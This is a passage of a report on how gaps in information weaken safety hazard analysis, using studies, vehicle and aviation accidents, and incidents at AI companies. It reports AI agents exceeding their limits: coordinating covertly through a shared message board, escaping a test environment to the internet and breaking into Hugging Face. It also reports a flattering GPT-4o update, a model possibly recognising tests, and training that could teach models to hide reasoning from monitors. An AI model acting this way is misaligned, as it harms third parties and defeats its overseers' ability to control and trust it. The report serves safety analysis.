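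*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) describes one such test, in which models had to list every sensor or actuator in a technical specification as preparation for an STPA. The researchers asked each model one to four times and compared its combined answers with the correct list. Recall, the share of correct items that a model found, rose quickly with the second attempt and then levelled off at around 92%. At that rate, a model would miss two parts in a system with 25, even though both are in the document. An analyst who relied on the model's list could then not consider 47 of the 300 possible pairs of parts, or 16%.

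In *SAFARI*, a larger test, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from hazard analyses by certified safety engineers in the car industry. In every case a car produces unintended drive force, but the road, weather, speeds and other traffic vary. The researchers gave these details to nine language models, including GPT-5.5, and asked them to describe what could happen, say who was in danger and rate the risk. Another model scored the descriptions against the engineers' own, and its scores closely matched human experts' scores on a sample.

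The models were almost perfect at naming the people in danger. Wu and colleagues call the models' accounts of the hazards plausible, but the best model scored only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well its chain of events matched the engineers' version. A major cause was that the models left out details of the situation that were critical to the hazard, even though the material they had received included them. Stronger models released since then may do better, but the result shows that giving an analyst a fact doesn't ensure that the analyst will use it.

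The models were also poor at rating risk. The best one scored 0.26 out of 1 on a measure that gives each risk class equal weight. Asking them to reason step by step before answering raised, from 14.9% to 41.0%, the share of cases in which they wrongly decided that a hazard needed no special safety measures.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool designed to prevent omissions. For every command in the control structure, the tool creates a slot for each of the four kinds of unsafe control action, and the language model must either fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five companies, this produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. These counts can't show that an analysis is complete, because the model draws up the control structure from the description it receives, and any command it leaves out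 gets no slots.

Their work also shows how hard it is to measure overlap between lists. An early version of the tool showed no agreement between two models because they had used different names for the same controllers. A later version compared the words in each entry, but for most kinds of entry its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a method that compares meanings. Applying the capture-recapture formula to model-written lists could therefore give a total several times too high just because the models phrase things differently.

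### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies gives some analysts a complete description of an AI system and others an incomplete one, then counts the hazards each group finds. As far as is known, no trial has varied how much engineers disclose to an AI safety team. This partly reflects a wider lack of experiments. In *System Safety Practice*, Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2019) searched the literature and found no published study of how well the approaches in use prevent software and control systems from contributing to hazards. The 124 practitioners they surveyed generally agreed that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and memory of earlier projects, so what people know and pass on should matter a good deal.

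A useful trial would need four groups of teams analysing the same AI product, for which the organisers had prepared a long reference list of hazards. Half of the teams would get a full description of the product, and half would get one that left out, say, the refund function and two other details. Within each half, some teams would use STPA and the rest would use no method. If the full description lengthened the lists about equally with and without STPA, that would support the explanations based on missing information. If it helped only the teams using STPA, the method would look more important. If STPA teams with the incomplete description asked about payments and discovered the refund function, that would suggest a good method can make up for some of what engineers leave out. To test this, the teams would need access to engineers who answer questions truthfully but don't volunteer information.

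Researchers could run a cheap version with language models. Hong and colleagues' analysis of a hiking app cost less than two dollars, so 100 runs with the sentence about refunds and 100 without it might cost under $400. Researchers could count the hazards missed when the sentence was removed, and how often the model's output included a question about refunds anyway. This would measure how much a missing detail harms the analysis, at least when a model does it. Researchers would have to study engineers to find out how often they leave such details out and whether they do so on purpose.

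## What accident investigations show about who knew what

Accident investigators can obtain a company's logs, emails and design documents, so they can sometimes establish who knew about a dangerous detail before the accident. Interviewers can rarely do this. Three well-documented cases are a death caused by an Uber test car, the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars. Only the Uber car was an AI system. The questions to ask about each case are which detail the safety analysis lacked, who had it, why it did not reach the people who needed it, and which hazard they missed as a result.

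### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

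The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Full braking could have begun up to 3.5 seconds after detection and still stopped the car in time. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions with each switch. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects that were either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

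The software also did not predict by default that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might cross the road. It could predict a crossing from the person's movements, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the danger came from a combination of factors, in this case the default and the loss of tracking history. An engineer who knew about the default could have assumed that tracking would make up for it, and would have been right if the software had kept that history.

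The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not just make it less severe. By then, hard braking could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

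The one-second delay probably made less difference than it appears to. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at the software's maximum from that instant would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would have been 30 to 35 mph. An analyst who knew about the delay but not the build-up limit would have greatly overestimated the benefit of removing the delay. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the limit fourfold.

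### Who at Uber knew about jaywalkers and phones

Uber's operations staff knew about jaywalkers. Trainee operators practised on a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies, and operators told the NTSB that they "routinely" met jaywalkers during tests, which the agency changed to "occasionally" in its analysis. Operators could flag odd behaviour by the car on a tablet, and they had a 10 to 15 minute debriefing after each shift.

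The developers probably knew that people jaywalk, but either had not worked out what their software would do about it or counted on the operator to step in. The NTSB does not establish which. It concludes that Uber failed to manage a risk it should have anticipated, and it criticises the company's risk assessment. It does not reproduce any list of hazards, so the report does not show whether jaywalking was missing from such a list or was on it with too low a score.

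The operators' phone use may be a better example of information that one group had and another needed. The emergency braking worked as intended only if an attentive person was ready to take over. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found from its in-car cameras that 18 operators had broken the rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Supervisors rarely checked the videos, usually only after someone reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show and looked up about a second before impact.

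Anyone who knew both how the braking worked and how often operators were caught with phones had good reason to worry. The NTSB does not report whether the managers who disciplined the operators told the developers about the phone use, so it is an inference that they did not. Uber's response to the crash gives this inference some support. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, outside reviewers recommended more ways for staff to communicate and give feedback, and Uber set up a team to improve the link between development and testing.

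Uber and Volvo both knew that the car's built-in emergency braking turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. Their reasons were that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. To notice this, someone had to compare the two braking systems and ask what would happen if the operator was not looking.

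It was not clear whose job that was. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees and a technical team for system safety, but no safety manager for road testing and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, took on the safety manager's duties. After the crash, Uber created a safety department independent of the development and testing teams.

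Investigators agreed on most of the facts but not on what to emphasise. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, agreed, but in an added statement he called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and also criticised the pedestrian and the federal road-safety regulator. Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, examines earlier influences, namely biases in how organisations make decisions about risk. For hazard analysis, the operator's distraction is a starting point for further questions, because Uber already knew that some operators used their phones.

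### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a sensor repeatedly set off MCAS. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

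The missing detail was how powerful MCAS had become. The version Boeing first described to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, worked only at high speed and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests had begun, Boeing extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Boeing also dropped the original requirement that a second type of sensor give a high reading before MCAS acted, so one faulty sensor could now trigger it.

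The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key FAA certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that Boeing had not updated the certification documents to match the new design. FAA staff who relied on those documents were therefore assessing a weaker system than the one on the plane.

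Boeing had identified and assessed the hazard of MCAS moving the tail when it shouldn't, but it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. In a separate 2019 review, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor would trigger, so the test pilots faced a simpler emergency than the airline pilots did.

The hazard had a row but its score was too low, as in the refund example where nobody reviews the payments. Nobody at Boeing corrected the score, though some staff had reason to doubt the assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. The report also concludes that the chief project engineer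 approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

According to AirInsight (2020), an aviation trade publication, the House investigators found that Boeing staff had raised concerns about the safety of MCAS, and that the company dealt with these concerns inadequately or dismissed them. Sharing more information would not have helped with them unless somebody had also been willing to act.

There is also evidence of deliberate concealment. In November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot, who dealt with the FAA on pilot training, discovered in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speed, and wrote to a colleague about having unknowingly lied to the regulators. Two months later, the pilot reminded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the training material. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted the chief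 technical pilot of fraud in 2022. The defence had argued that Boeing's engineers had not told the pilot about the change.

Investigators disagreed about how far up the blame went within Boeing. The House committee blamed "a lack of transparency on the part of Boeing's management", along with engineers' faulty assumptions and poor oversight by the FAA. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) describes the finding more bluntly as deception by the company. The Justice Department said that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. Only the committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, which cites Boeing and the FAA's view that the certification was compliant as proof that the rules are broken. A few months earlier, a committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary had judged the certification system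 effective.

### A new ignition switch with an old part number

Engineers at General Motors (GM) knew by the mid-2000s that the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several similar cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn off the engine while the car was moving. GM treated this as a customer inconvenience, not a safety problem. The engineers who made that judgement did not realise that turning the switch also disabled the airbags. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

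The hazard in GM's cars came from the interaction of two parts that different people understood. The engineers who dealt with stalling knew about the loose ignition switch, and others at GM knew when the airbags had power. In an FMEA, the row "switch turns by itself" would probably get a low severity score until someone listed the loss of airbag power as an effect.

A second missing detail then hid the first. In 2006, the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version but kept the old part number. Colleagues who later investigated why airbags had failed to inflate in Cobalts noticed that the failures were concentrated in older cars. According to GM's records, old and new cars had the same switch, so the switch seemed an unlikely cause. In 2013, an engineer working for the family of a dead driver discovered the difference by comparing an old switch with a newer one.

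The change was an improvement, so someone might not think of it as a hazard, but safety analysts rely on part numbers to know which version of a part is in which car. An AI company would create the same problem if it replaced the model behind a product and kept the same version name in its logs. Analysts investigating a run of bad answers would then compare conversations from two models as if they came from one.

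GM's investigators asked the engineer who had approved the new version of the switch. The engineer told them that nothing relevant about the switch had changed, and later said that they did not remember approving the new version. A direct question can distinguish oversight from concealment only if the person remembers the answer, and several years had passed by the time the investigators asked.

GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate, and his 2014 report describes committees and departments that passed the problem to one another for years without anyone taking responsibility for it. The Justice Department looked at what happened once staff understood the defect, and in a 2015 settlement GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to the road-safety regulator from spring 2012 until February 2014. The two accounts are compatible because they mostly cover different periods.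 For most of the decade, the people investigating the problem did not understand it. By the last two years some people at GM did, and the company kept it from the regulator.

### Concealment, outdated analysis and missing responsibility

The three cases contain different mixtures of deliberate concealment, analysis that no longer matched the product, and work that nobody was responsible for.

| Case | Deliberate concealment | Outdated analysis | Nobody responsible |
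|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | The NTSB reports none before the crash | Possibly, after Uber went from two operators to one | No safety manager for road testing |
| 737 MAX | Boeing admitted that two pilots deceived the FAA | The documents described a weaker MCAS | No one at the FAA reviewed MCAS as a whole |
| GM switch | GM admitted keeping the defect from the regulator | Records treated two switches as one | Committees passed the problem around |

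These cases provide less evidence than their reputation suggests of engineers holding details back. None of the three investigations documents an engineer who knowingly hid a detail from the company's own safety analysts at the design stage. The closest case is the GM engineer who gave a false answer about the switch, and the reason for that answer remains disputed. Where companies admitted concealment, they had kept information from a regulator after the original mistakes were made. Concealment still mattered because it removed a chance to correct those mistakes. If FAA training staff had known about the more powerful MCAS, they might have insisted that pilots learn about it.

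The structural view fits better because, in all three cases, people in different parts of an organisation each knew part of the answer, a pattern Vaughan called structural secrecy. In the Boeing case, knowledge was also divided within the regulator. Some of the gaps were mundane, as the structural view predicts, such as a part number or a document that nobody updated.

A better method could also have helped, at least in principle. If analysts had applied STPA's prompts to the Uber car's braking command, their answers would have included the software failing to recognise a pedestrian and waiting one second after recognising an emergency. For MCAS, analysts would have had to ask what the pilots would see and hear when a sensor failed. But these questions would have helped only if the analysts had the current design; at GM, even a perfect method would have produced the wrong answer if applied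 to the official parts list.

### Why accidents are a biased sample

After an accident, it is easy to see which questions people should have asked. Appicharla warns of hindsight bias, which leads people to exaggerate what others could have foreseen, and outcome bias, which leads them to judge a decision by its result. Uber's delay before braking looks reckless now, but if the software had braked hard for a plastic bag and caused a pile-up, investigators might have asked why Uber had no such delay.

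Investigators also depend on what they can obtain. Uber supplied the data from its driving system and ran the simulation that showed its revised software would have prevented the crash. The House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records, but records don't include conversations nobody wrote down or details nobody thought to mention. Investigators may therefore be more likely to find deliberate concealment when someone mentioned it in a message than when people were more careful about what they wrote.

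The most serious limitation of this evidence is that investigators study accidents and not the projects that went well. Suppose they examine ten accidents and find that an important detail failed to reach the analysts in nine of them. Whether this suggests that such gaps contribute to accidents depends on how common the gaps are in projects that went well.

| 1,000 projects, of which 10 have accidents | If 200 projects have a gap | If 900 projects have a gap |
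|---|---|---|
| Accidents among projects with a gap | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
| Accidents among projects without a gap | 1 of 800 (0.125%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| How much riskier a gap makes a project | 36 times | No riskier |

In both situations, investigators would find gaps in nine out of ten accidents. They could not tell whether the gaps contributed to the accidents or were irrelevant unless they knew how many accident-free projects had similar gaps.

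The Uber case shows that a company can have a serious gap in its safety analysis for a long time without an accident that reveals it. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. None of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber recorded in autonomous mode over about 18 months involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. This record does not mean that the software was safe, since its versions changed and operators may have stepped in when pedestrians appeared. To find out how often serious gaps persist without an accident, researchers would have to examine the safety analyses of systems that have never had one.

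## What incidents and audits at AI companies show

The United States has no agency that investigates AI failures the way the NTSB investigates crashes. Outsiders learn who knew what inside an AI company mostly from the company itself, its current and former staff, or people suing it. The most detailed account is about OpenAI, whose AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests in July 2026.

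### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a test of how well two of the company's models could find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. It ran the models as agents, meaning they could use software tools over many steps. It turned off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them.

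Agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. Agents also got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

The hazard was that agents under test could act on systems outside the test. The agents could communicate through the shared service, and they could reach the internet without permission. Both details pointed to the hazard, and people at OpenAI had seen signs of both by late May, about six weeks before the intrusion.

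### The warning signs and who saw them

The last column of the table covers OpenAI's threat model, a security team's description of who might attack a system and how. A threat model serves much the same purpose as a list of hazards.

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Who saw it | Did it reach the people in charge of safety and security? | Did the threat model change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs start leaving messages for each other | OpenAI mentions nobody who noticed at the time | OpenAI does not say | OpenAI reports no change |
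| Late May | An agent uses the message board, and agents get onto the internet without permission | An unnamed internal team | OpenAI does not say whether the team told anyone | OpenAI reports no change |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious network activity | Responders, who trace it to test agents using the shared service as a message board | On-call staff knew; OpenAI does not say whether they told their leaders | OpenAI reports no change, and the test run continued |
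| 4–5 July | The shared service breaks down | Incident responders, who find that its administrator controls have been compromised | Yes, as a security incident | OpenAI fixed specific weaknesses but reports no wider change |
| 8–13 July | Agents get back onto the internet and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI mentions nobody who noticed at the time | Only after an alert on 19 July | Yes, after the incident |

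OpenAI does not say what the team that saw the message board in May did next. The team may have noticed an odd message and thought no more of it, which would fit the structural view. It may have kept quiet to avoid interrupting a training run, which would be withholding. Or it may have told someone who did nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these happened.

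The alert on 27 June is harder to explain as a failure of communication between engineers and a safety team, because communication seems to have failed inside the security organisation. The responders who investigated the alert already knew that agents were using the service as a message board. Eight days later, when the service broke down, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this alert among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

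After the outage, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weaknesses it had found and notified the software's maker. The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had internet access and a new message board.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, after an internal alert led its staff to stolen credentials that Hugging Face recognised.

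OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as the technical report. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary that they "should have".

### What OpenAI's controls were meant to stop

OpenAI lists three risks that its network controls were supposed to address: uncontrolled outgoing traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and network activity that nobody could trace to a particular model. It chose them "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". Cooperation between agents on separate tasks is not among them. OpenAI has not published a hazard analysis of the test environment or said whether it did one, so it may have overlooked cooperation, or considered it and scored the risk too low. The NTSB's report also leaves it unclear whether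 Uber overlooked jaywalking or scored it too low.

OpenAI now advises organisations to expect attackers that work without human direction, share discoveries and combine several weaknesses. It warns that people may miss such combinations if they assess each weakness separately. Leveson makes a similar argument for STPA. An FMEA row for the shared service would probably have described how the service could break down. An STPA control structure would have shown every agent connected to the same service, which might have led an analyst to ask whether one agent's files could reach another. This is hindsight, and OpenAI's account gives no evidence that any particular method would have prompted the question in time.

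The test's creators had warned that some of the tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved (93%/198 compared with 7%/700).

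A list of tasks that no model can solve becomes relevant to safety when combined with two facts about the prototype: OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent, and some of its training had rewarded it for getting around its limits. Without those facts, the list looks like a matter for whoever maintains the test. The people who trained the model would have known that it was persistent, but OpenAI says it learned about the rewards for workarounds only during its investigation, when it reviewed records of past training. So even an analyst who had interviewed everyone involved might not have learned all three facts.

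### Why OpenAI first saw a security problem

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" because it involved a compromised platform. It later concluded that misalignment had driven the intrusion. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developers did not intend.

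The alerts probably influenced this first impression. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misalignment. It used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July were therefore about networks, an outage and credentials, and the people who responded were looking for a security breach.

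The two descriptions lead to different repairs. If the cause is a software weakness, it is reasonable to fix it and restart the tests. But a model that looks for a way around its limits whenever a task is too hard will probably look for another weakness. These would be separate entries in the causes column of an FMEA, and the fixes of early July addressed only the software.

OpenAI had some warning that misalignment was possible. In May, it had disclosed that a different internal model got around its restrictions to post test results on a public website instead of in the company's own messaging system (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI does not say whether the people who handled the July outage knew about that case or thought it relevant.

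*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI found more misalignment once it began reviewing its agents' past activity month by month for it. Some agents had posted material on other organisations' websites, which OpenAI says falls outside the usual security categories. The company also found 53 instances of agents uploading users' images to image-hosting sites. This supports the view that the search method affects what a company finds, since staff who sort events into security categories can overlook behaviour that fits none of them.

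### What OpenAI changed in its incident response

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misalignment to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The procedure is supposed to define which kinds of behaviour staff must report, which teams must take part in the response, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. The behaviours that would trigger it include unauthorised coordination between agents, so if it had been in place in May, the team that saw the message board would have had a reason to report it. OpenAI was still developing much of the procedure in August 2026.

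OpenAI has also connected its monitoring of models' reasoning to alerts that reach staff at any hour. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, on-call staff correctly worked out what the agents were doing but advised that there was no need to stop the run. Under the new rule, an alert of that kind would have led to a pause if OpenAI had classed it among the most severe.

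OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they would probably do less well against behaviour nobody has seen before.

### What executives were allegedly told

Some employees' accounts differ from the technical report, which gives the impression that important people did not know enough. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by Business Standard, two employees emailed top executives months before the incident because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released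 on time.

The Times saw the messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no further security measures comes from unnamed workers. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story, dates internal complaints about the company's security practices to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company takes every safety report seriously and has special channels for raising concerns.

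California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The distinction matters for hazard analysis because better communication might have helped if OpenAI missed the signs, but executives who ignored them already had the information. The state also alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI's report credits an internal alert. The company argues that the lawsuit is about a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

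Of the three explanations, the structural one fits the published facts best, because different groups at OpenAI knew about the message board, the impossible tasks and the outage. The narrow threat model offers some support for the view that method matters. Nothing published so far shows an engineer withholding a detail from a safety team, though OpenAI's silence about the team in May means this can't be ruled out. If the reported emails are accurate, staff also raised concerns and their superiors went ahead anyway, as happened at Boeing. None of the three explanations covers that cause.

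### Two disputes over a joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models for serious risks before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had approved it only afterwards.

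Microsoft has therefore admitted the central fact, but other parts of the story rest on journalism and the memories of former directors. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reports that nobody told OpenAI's board of directors about the skipped review. The independent directors learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

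Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof, she learned that the safety board had approved only one. Toner said publicly in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, dates from 2023. Hagey reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the joint safety board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so. Altman may have misunderstood the lawyer or misled Murati. Hagey does not identify a hazard that anyone missed as a result.

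These episodes contributed to the directors' loss of trust in Altman. They dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. According to the company's summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security.

If the reports are right, in both cases someone kept information from people responsible for oversight, so they are closer to the withholding view than the Hugging Face incident is. But the people who allegedly withheld it were executives, and in the India case an employee, who may or may not have been an engineer, told the directors. The cases also show how much can depend on whether a company holds a review at all. Even a poor hazard analysis might find half of a system's hazards, but a safety board can't find any in a model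 it never sees. Other people at the companies may still have found some, since OpenAI also tested GPT-4 separately.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or making a bad decision. OpenAI started withdrawing it three days later and published an explanation on 2 May.

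Before the release, the update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The tests OpenAI used to approve releases did not check for excessive agreement, although its researchers had been discussing that risk for some time. The company gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

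OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged excessive agreement. The New York Times reported in November 2025, based on interviews with employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users and had set up a channel to discuss the problem. If the newspaper is right, the testers had identified the hazard more precisely than OpenAI described.

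Either way, the testers shared what they knew, and the people who approved the release heard at least some of it. The case mainly supports the view that method matters, because nothing in OpenAI's process turned "slightly off" into a hazard that somebody could test for. It gives little support to the structural view and none to the withholding view. An analyst using STPA's prompts might have asked when a reassuring answer would be unsafe and written down "the model agrees with a user who has stopped taking their medication", which testers could then have tried.

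OpenAI also had an incentive to believe the numbers, since a version that people like is good for business. After the incident, the company said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the measurements looked good, and would give more weight to testers' impressions, though this is harder to do when a delay is expensive.

### What outside reviewers were allowed to see

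In the outside reviews of AI developers from 2025 and 2026 described here, reviewers mostly examined a report or a set of tests, and the companies decided what the reviewers could see. None of the reviews was a full audit of a company's hazard analysis process.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. They produced a 91-page analysis of how the agents had worked together, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The sighting in late May, the alert on 27 June and the response to the outage all came before that period, and the alert that led to an investigation came after it. The independent review therefore did not cover the events in which information failed to reach the people who needed it, and OpenAI's own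 account remains the main source for those events.

Reviewers can find more when they have more information. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous someone could make them by retraining them. It asked METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to check its method. The reviewers received a draft paper and unpublished details about the training data and the tests, and had an hour to question the researchers.

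The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One change replaced an outdated test of knowledge about viruses. OpenAI's experts presumably could have noticed that the test was old, which suggests that a fresh reader can find gaps even when no one has hidden them. The figures come from OpenAI, and a count of recommendations gives little indication of how serious the remaining gaps were.

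METR's evaluation of GPT-5, also from August 2025, was closer to a process audit in that OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had developed the model. The answers gave METR information it could not have got from testing, but METR had to take most of them on trust. Because METR's report drew on confidential information, OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve it before publication. Readers have no way to check whether OpenAI removed anything important.

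Anthropic has let METR review its reports on the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the work it is doing. METR agreed in October 2025, and again in March 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, that the risk was very low, but it disagreed with parts of Anthropic's reasoning. For instance, it was concerned that Opus 4.6 might have recognised some tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour in them weaker evidence of low risk.

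In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error during training had let the software that scores a model's work see the model's private reasoning. The error affected about 8% of one type of training episode for Claude Mythos Preview, and it also affected Opus 4.6. Safety staff read this reasoning to look for signs of bad intentions, and a model may learn to hide those signs if training rewards reasoning that looks good. METR had published its review of the Opus 4.6 report in March, before Anthropic disclosed the error.

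Anthropic's staff apparently had not noticed the error, so nobody seems to have withheld it from METR, and even an honest answer to a direct question would have been wrong. The case supports the structural view, or the sceptics' point that some details are not yet available when analysts ask for them. A check of the training code or the logs might have revealed the error, but interviews alone could not have.

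*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are accurate. If they are, OpenAI kept from a regulator the kind of record that a hazard analyst needs. The lawsuit does not establish whether OpenAI's own safety team had the full list.

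## Whether safety analysts should sit inside engineering teams, and what they may see

How much a safety team knows about a system depends partly on where its analysts work and which files they may open. Suppose the online shop's engineers decide to let the assistant pay refunds. An analyst who sits with them may hear about it the same day, while one in a separate department may read about it weeks later, or never. But the analyst on the engineering team shares its launch date, and may find it awkward to ask for a delay if the same manager sets everyone's pay.

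As far as is known, nobody has compared the hazard lists that embedded and independent analysts produce at an AI company. Both sides of this dispute argue from accidents, interviews and the practices of older industries.

### What analysts gain by joining the team

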